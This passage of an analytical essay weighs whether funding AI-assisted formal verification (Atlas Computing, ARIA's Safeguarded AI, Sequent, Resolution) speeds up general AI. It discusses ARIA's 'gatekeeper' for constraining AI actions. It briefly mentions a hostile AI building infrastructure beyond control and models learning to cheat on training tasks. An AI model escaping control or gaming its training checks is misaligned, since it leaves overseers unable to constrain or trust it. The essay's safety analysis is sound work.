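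Eight months later the Lean result was out of date. Yao tested GPT-5.4 on 423 of the Lean tasks, on which GPT-5 had originally scored 22.5 per cent. GPT-5.4 scored 24.6 per cent in a similar set-up with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, access to Mathlib search and up to 50 calls per task, it scored 95.0 per cent. It had already reached 60.3 per cent with ten calls, at about 26 cents per solved task, assuming favourable pricing. These were small, self-contained problems with the specifications already written, but for such problems Atlas was right that AI could make proofs cheap.

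By October 2026, AI systems could solve nearly all of the problems in the older benchmarks. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) built a proving system around Anthropic's Fable-5 model without training it further. The system proved or refuted the statements in all 189 tasks of one benchmark Yao had used. The group then generated harder problems from working Rust programs, and the system proved 52.7 per cent of a sample of 2,000 statements, with half an hour for each.

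This is close to the opposite of what Atlas had hoped for. Its paper proposed developing AI architectures that produce verified outputs instead of making transformer-based language models (the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude) more capable. But those language models learned to verify. A company that wants verified software now has a reason to buy access to the strongest general model available, and its money helps pay for the next one. The new verification tasks may also help train that model. Ganguly and colleagues propose using theirs as reinforcement learning rewards, though they did not test this.

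The remaining work is also hard to separate from general AI. The best agent that Ye and colleagues tested fully solved 27 of 43 software projects, each with several interdependent parts. Agents tended to fail when a property depended on several parts at once, because they proved each statement separately instead of building reusable results. An AI that overcame this weakness would be better at verification, and probably at managing any large codebase.

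Verification companies might still divert engineers who would otherwise have joined a general AI laboratory, but nobody seems to have counted them. Without such evidence there is little reason to think that c is negative, so Atlas, like any other funder, has to weigh the benefits of its work against the acceleration it causes. But its defensive argument does not depend on diversion. Even if general models write the proofs, verified software could protect a power grid from attacks by models that companies were going to build anyway.

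### Harms that a specification can miss

For software, the immediate problem is that specifications contain mistakes. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their specifications and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. Some had lost requirements when a language model translated them, and others were incomplete when people wrote them. Ye and colleagues reviewed every specification by hand, then let AI agents submit formal proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference program was wrong. The agents found several errors that the reviewers had missed.

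Atlas wants its users to do this sort of examination, but it works better on some mistakes than on others. A proof can show that two requirements contradict each other, but it cannot reveal that someone forgot to protect the other accounts in the toy bank, because the specification is still consistent. Miyazono has suggested looking for omissions by grouping the states that a program can reach, labelling the groups, and checking whether the labels separate intended behaviour from unintended. A person might then notice a group of states that nobody had thought to forbid.

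*The Specification Spectrum* rightly objects that proving an AI-generated system completely correct requires first writing a flawless and comprehensive specification. But HACMS achieved a good deal by proving only a few well-chosen properties.

A harder objection concerns harm to the outside world. In an online debate in 2024, a critic of formal verification as a route to AI safety argued that physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules that a proof could use. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who has written about provably safe AI with the physicist Max Tegmark, replied that the known laws of physics already cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. Another participant answered that engineers get from those laws to usable models by making approximations specific to each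 problem, and that they rely on experiments to choose the approximations. Omohundro may be right about the laws, but a proof about a drug or a power station still depends on an accurate model of that particular system.

Another participant thought the difficulty arises even when everything involved is software. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But to state the requirement that a program never harm another computer, the programmer would have to describe every way every other system could break, including, for example, an undiscovered flaw in a database server that an ordinary-looking series of requests would trigger. The participant added that the task would be harder still for synthetic DNA.

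Omohundro replied that he had a narrower aim, which was to design infrastructure so that a specified class of adversaries provably could not break specified safety criteria. Verifying arbitrary programs is impossible in general, but engineers could write programs with verification in mind, as HACMS did successfully. This reply covers attacks on a verified system, but not what the system itself might do to everything else. When somebody pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure out of reach, Omohundro agreed that this might be a huge problem. His long-term solution would require all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expected the period before that existed to be the most dangerous.

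The exchange leaves Atlas's case for cybersecurity largely intact but gives much less support to its launch plan, which anticipated specifying safety properties about "states of the world". Quinn Dougherty, whose newsletter is discussed above, calls the two difficulties the "world-spec gap" and the "elicitation problem". The first covers attacks that a specification does not represent, such as reading a secret key from a chip's power use. The second is getting people to state what they want. Dougherty dropped "guaranteed safe AI" from the newsletter's title partly because the word "guarantee" does not suggest one imperfect layer of protection among several. In *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?*, Dougherty also urged somebody to fund an organization for elicitation and for checking that specifications are right.

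### From verification tools to neglected risks

Atlas had been moving towards that problem. In 2024 it began building prototypes and published a survey, written with the Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute, of possible AI tools for verification specialists. It then took up the elicitation problem directly with a grant from Schmidt Sciences, whose award page, *Evan Miyazono*, describes a tool for generating, reviewing and validating specifications. By April 2025, according to *Atlas Computing updates* (2025), Atlas had agreed to work on specifications while the Beneficial AI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the vericoding benchmark, worked on proving that code meets them.

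That August, Atlas changed its strategy. It would list the most important neglected problems of powerful AI and help specialists start solving them, whether through a company, a nonprofit or a government. Miyazono also became a research fellow at Convergent Research, the parent of the Lean FRO. He took much of his verification work there because he thought it made more sense at the scale of a focused research organization.

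By April 2026 the change had reached Atlas's home page, *Sourcing owners for neglected AI risks*. Atlas now identifies problems that nobody is responsible for, drafts milestones, finds early funders and recruits an expert to take over. The page still uses verification as its example. A common proposal for AI cybersecurity pairs one system that finds flaws with another that fixes them, but the first would be a powerful weapon if attackers obtained it. With verification, the page argues, programmers could prove that a new version of their software is free of bugs without first finding the flaws in the old one. Like Kalil's "hack-proof", this promises too much, but it is a clearer reason than the 2024 paper gave for preferring proofs to bug-finding AI. The page does not mention the hope of drawing research away from general AI.

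The page also says that Miyazono is designing a focused research organization with Convergent Research to build tools that generate and validate specifications. This closely matches the organization that Convergent is preparing under Mike Dodds. Jason Gross, whose experiments at Atlas suggested that existing AI was good enough for meaningful progress on verification, has left to start a company, Theorem Labs. Atlas itself continues some of the technical work. Miyazono (2026) reported in *Atlas Computing updates* that Atlas researcher Alexandre Rademaker was leading the technical side of CSLib, a library of undergraduate computer science in Lean, and had launched a project to formalize Amazon's code for arithmetic on very large numbers, which cryptography depends on.

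## Safety grantmakers: ARIA, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others

ARIA, the British research funder, has publicly explained how it weighs the dangers of its own work and how its position has changed. Its Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million for mid-2024 to the end of 2027. In 2024 ARIA planned to develop the programme's most sensitive AI in secret, because it thought people could misuse the results. By late 2025 it was inviting AI companies to train their models on its tools.

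### The plan for a gatekeeper

The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, thought the usual safety tests could not give enough assurance. Developers run a model on a fixed list of questions, or ask skilled people to provoke it into unsafe behaviour, but neither method covers everything users will later try. In ARIA's first thesis for the programme, from February 2024, he proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits.

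For an electricity grid, for example, engineers would use AI to help them write a mathematical model and a specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout. A more powerful AI would train a controller and produce evidence that it keeps to the limit. A simple checker would then accept or reject the evidence, though the guarantee would be only as reliable as the model of the grid.

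Besides safer grids, Dalrymple hoped for an agreement between rival powers to use superhuman AI only inside such systems. He argued that they might agree if they believed the approach would mature soon enough and earn enough in the meantime. In a simplified game-theory model, he assumed a prevailing belief that the approach would take 30 years of research and earn 3 per cent of the profits of unconstrained AI. If a successful programme changed that belief to 13 years and 6 per cent, cooperation would become a rational choice. These figures are assumptions, but they show how large a benefit ARIA had in mind. In the inequality above, B would include an agreement to hold back the most dangerous uses of AI.

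### Conditions on the machine-learning award

ARIA divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications, and it considered the machine learning dangerous. An AI that can build a controller for any specification can also build one for a harmful specification. Dalrymple warned that success, while reducing the risk of accidents, would "substantially facilitate AI misuse", so the results must not spread irreversibly.

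ARIA therefore attached strict conditions to the machine-learning award, which was £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget. In its April 2025 call for proposals, ARIA said the money would go to a single non-profit with first-class security and a process for deciding whether to publish papers, release model weights or give access to its systems. In its second call, in June, ARIA barred companies and universities from hosting the work themselves, because it did not expect them to meet its standards for governance and security. They could instead set up a separate British non-profit, with a board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about the technology served humanity. Applicants also had to find at least £3.6 million from other funders.

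ARIA allowed applicants up to 40 pages for the organisational questions but only 10 for the technical ones. It set aside £1 million for up to five teams to prepare proposals, and warned that it might choose none of them. To assess counterfactual effects, it also required applicants to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do, then forecast their own progress over two years while allowing for general improvement in AI. This is a more exact version of the AI for Math Fund's business-as-usual test.

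ARIA justified the secrecy mainly by the risk of misuse, but it would also have limited capability spillover, since AI companies couldn't copy training methods they hadn't seen. However, ARIA also suggested in the call that leading AI companies might create affiliated non-profits, "expanding the market for their AI capabilities" into critical infrastructure. Selling frontier models to more customers would give these companies more money to train new ones.

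The secrecy never covered the tools, which ARIA planned from the start to release as open-source software, partly so that different parties could check evidence from each other's AI systems. The tools would include an interface through which a training program could submit a neural network with proofs about it, and receive counterexamples or error messages when a proof failed. ARIA intended the interface for the secure non-profit, but any AI company could have connected its own training program.

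### Capabilities that arrive by default

Close to the application deadline in autumn 2025, Dalrymple told colleagues that ARIA would probably not choose any team. The chief technology officer suggested stopping the process, and ARIA did. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said a dedicated team now seemed much less valuable because "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". Four or five frontier models in a row had exceeded his expectations.

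That is a good reason to spend the money on something else, but it doesn't show whether the original grant would have been safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2024 the award would have brought useful verification forward by 24 months and dangerous AI capability forward by one month. If faster progress elsewhere cuts both effects to a quarter, they become six months and about a week. Both sides of the inequality shrink by the same factor, so whether the grant passes the test doesn't change. It would be worse value for money, though, because ARIA would pay the same £18 million for a quarter of the benefit.

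If a capability will arrive anyway, the case for secrecy is weaker, because a locked facility protects nobody from a capability that companies already sell. ARIA made a similar point when it dropped a planned round of funding for power grids and other physical systems. In 2024 it had assumed that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available", but it now considered that assumption false.

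### The zlib proof as a test of the forecast

Dalrymple cited measurements by METR, a non-profit that tracks the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. These measurements are only indirect evidence of how well AI can prove mathematical statements. The zlib proof described earlier, which came three months after the interview, is better evidence. ARIA had planned to pay a team to adapt general models for this kind of proof search, but a general-purpose AI produced the zlib proof without such adaptation.

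The result supports Dalrymple's forecast for ordinary software, as do Yao's later results with GPT-5.4. But ARIA's award was for AI that could turn expert knowledge into mathematical models of the world, reason consistently about uncertain facts in those models, verify that a plan was safe, and train controllers with guarantees. The zlib proof concerns only verification, and an easy case of it, because a compression library always gives the same output for the same input and a single line can state that decompression undoes compression. The operator of a power grid has to allow for weather, broken equipment and faulty measurements, and the zlib proof is no evidence that AI can model those well enough to support a guarantee.

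Funders also contributed something to the capability. The model wrote its proof in Lean, which donors had supported since 2023, and it had presumably learned from public Lean code, including Mathlib. The zlib case suggests that ARIA did not need to pay for a specialised model, but it does not show that models would have gained the ability as soon without public libraries. A donor to Mathlib therefore can't use it to argue that the donation had no effect on AI capabilities.

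### Who gains from the "win-win"

After cancelling the award, ARIA moved the £18 million to the open-source toolkit, which it had first designed for controlling physical systems and now widened to cover software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple expected both ARIA and the AI companies to benefit, which he called a "win-win". AI companies are looking for hard new tasks on which to train their models, and the toolkit would supply them, along with worked examples such as a verified firewall. A company would train its model to write code together with a proof. A trusted kernel would accept only proofs that cover every case, so cheating would be harder than with ordinary software tests. The next generation of models would be better at formal proof, and their release would make the toolkit more useful to everyone who had it.

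Each step is plausible. But ARIA intends the companies to gain, so "spillover" is again not quite the right word. Dalrymple said the companies could use the toolkit "to advance formal reasoning capabilities". In the interview he did not discuss whether the training would also improve their models in other ways, or whether that would be bad.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with the reason for cancelling the award. If AI companies will soon have strong provers anyway, ARIA's tasks will add little. But Dalrymple thought the tasks could prove "invaluable" to the companies, and if they do, ARIA is partly responsible for the capability arriving sooner. Both claims could be true if general skill at proof is coming regardless and ARIA's tasks mainly add a narrow skill, such as verifying firewalls. Nobody has measured how narrow the effect would be.

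The harm may well be small, since none of the training experiments described earlier found a net gain in general ability from Lean. A company that trains on ARIA's tasks will probably drop some others, so c depends on how much better ARIA's tasks are than the ones they replace. If they replace tasks on which models learn to cheat, the models could be more trustworthy. Still, a company would choose ARIA's tasks because it expected them to make its model more capable.

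The benefit ARIA claims has changed. In ARIA's second thesis, written in May 2026, Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, says the programme now aims to make society more resilient, both because of the speed of AI progress and because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. That agreement was the main link between ARIA's work and any restraint on advanced AI. Without it, B consists mostly of more secure software and infrastructure, while H is as large as before. Secure software has become more valuable now that AI can carry out more cyberattacks, but Ammann does not weigh this in the thesis against the harm of bringing advanced AI forward.

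### What the toolkit money buys

Some parts of the toolkit would be more useful to AI companies than other parts. ARIA wants proof checking that runs in parallel and close to the model writing the proofs, so that many agents can try ideas without waiting for each other. Reinforcement learning depends on the same loop of attempt and check, so speeding it up would make training cheaper. ARIA also wants the system to store counterexamples from failed attempts, which would give a model more to learn from than a pass or fail.

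ARIA is also funding ways to help people find hidden assumptions in a specification and follow research that AI agents carry out much faster than humans could. Companies could use these too, but mainly to supervise their models. Dalrymple's forecast is a stronger argument for this work than for faster checking, because if AI will soon write the proofs anyway, the remaining risk lies mostly in the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine.

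The governance conditions ended with the award. ARIA still funds research into who should decide what risks are acceptable and how institutions can remain accountable. But the toolkit is open-source or permissively licensed by default, and the second thesis describes no release review like the one ARIA had demanded of the non-profit. Under a permissive licence, a company can train on the toolkit without accepting any safety conditions, which leaves ARIA little to bargain with. Ammann's list of open questions includes whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030 and who will maintain the tools after the programme ends, but not whether the tools will speed up general AI.

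ARIA's newest grants are easier to justify. Its current programme page invites teams to build security-critical software and write machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams must specify which threats the software should withstand, and a separate group of specialists attacks the result after each eight-week cycle. Dougherty said this kind of deliberate security work would not happen by default. AI companies could still train on any proofs the teams publish, but ARIA would also have funded usable software.

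ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 smaller projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each. One is FV-Spec, a large benchmark for software verification that Mike Dodds and Ledah Casburn are building at Galois. Researchers can use a benchmark to see what AI cannot yet verify, but a company can also train AI on the same problems. Ganguly and colleagues proposed such training for their own benchmark.

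### Jaan Tallinn and Sequent

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives money to AI safety and invests in AI companies. He led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. He is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of Atlas Computing's largest early supporters. The fund asks several recommenders to assess each application and combines their views, so they may support the same grant for different reasons. Atlas justified its work by promising to advance only capabilities that reduce risk, but the fund's recommenders may have had other reasons for supporting it.

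In November 2026 Tallinn's investment firm, Metaplanet, co-led a $2.2 million funding round for Sequent, a London start-up. *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe* (Dina, 2026) describes Sequent's product, Alan. An engineer states a safety rule in ordinary language, an AI searches for a proof that the code obeys the rule, and a proof checker called HOL4 accepts or rejects every step.

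Sequent grew out of a flaw in the compiler for Vyper, a programming language used on the Ethereum blockchain. A compiler translates code into instructions for a machine, so a flaw in it can make a correct program behave wrongly. Charles Cooper, now Sequent's chief executive, accidentally introduced the flaw in 2021, and in July 2023 attackers used it to take more than $60 million from the exchange Curve and other projects. Ramana Kumar, a former safety researcher at Google DeepMind who had helped create a verified compiler, offered to help prove Vyper's compiler correct, and he and Cooper founded Sequent.

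Curve is now the company's first paying customer. Curve keeps depositors' money in pools, and for one kind of pool Alan has proved a limit on how much any user could extract from the depositors, whatever steps the user takes and in whatever order. Tech.eu's *Anthropic backer Jaan Tallinn backs Sequent* (2026) reports that the company will focus on blockchain programs first. Cooper thinks banks and governments will need the same protection, because they have relied on keeping old code private and AI is making that less effective. He argues that cheap proofs would give the advantage back to defenders.

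That is a founder's case for the product, and Metaplanet may have invested for other reasons, including profit. Sequent looks fairly safe on the inequality. It sells protection for particular programs, and its proofs are in HOL4, so they don't directly add to the Lean libraries that AI companies train on. Its benefit is also small so far, and will stay small unless the method spreads well beyond cryptocurrency.

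### Coefficient Giving and Resolution

A non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving also launched as Sequent. Two weeks later it changed its name to Resolution because, Irving explained, it had discovered the start-up of the same name. Tallinn's firm backed the start-up. Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, funds Resolution.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes an initial $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The total is about five times what the AI for Math Fund has committed. Resolution will use the money for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and it wants AI to do part of the theoretical work. It argues that frontier models can now make real progress on theory, and that theorists can check answers more reliably than researchers who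 try to raise scores in experiments.

Resolution justifies moving quickly by pointing to AI companies, which it believes could build superintelligence within a few years. It wants safety researchers to have resources comparable to those companies'. It rules out large training runs, which removes one way its work could advance AI capabilities. But methods for automating theoretical research could also help AI companies automate their own, and Resolution does not discuss that risk in its announcement.

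When the non-profit launched as Sequent, it credited Irving with an important early role in establishing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Sequent called this today's primary alignment technique. The technique also made chatbots much more useful, and so easier to sell, and is a well-known example of safety research that advanced AI capabilities.

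These reasons come from the grantee, Resolution, rather than from Coefficient Giving. Resolution says the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. ARIA gave applicants more than three months to answer its governance questions about a much smaller award. Coefficient Giving may have asked similar questions in private, but ARIA published its own, so outsiders can judge them. Resolution plans to pass on a small part of the money, some of it to "shared community infrastructure that we depend on". It does not say whether that includes Lean or Mathlib.

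Public money has also supported alignment research. The Alignment Team at the UK government's AI Security Institute ran the £30 million Alignment Project, and some of the team's researchers later founded Resolution.

Resolution expects that much more money may soon reach AI safety, through the OpenAI Foundation and from people who made fortunes when Anthropic's shares began trading. As more donors arrive, each one is likely to make less difference, because someone else would probably have funded the same work. Some of these donors may also still hold shares in AI companies, in which case faster progress in AI capabilities would give them more money to donate. A safety funder is supposed to count that faster progress as a harm when assessing a grant.
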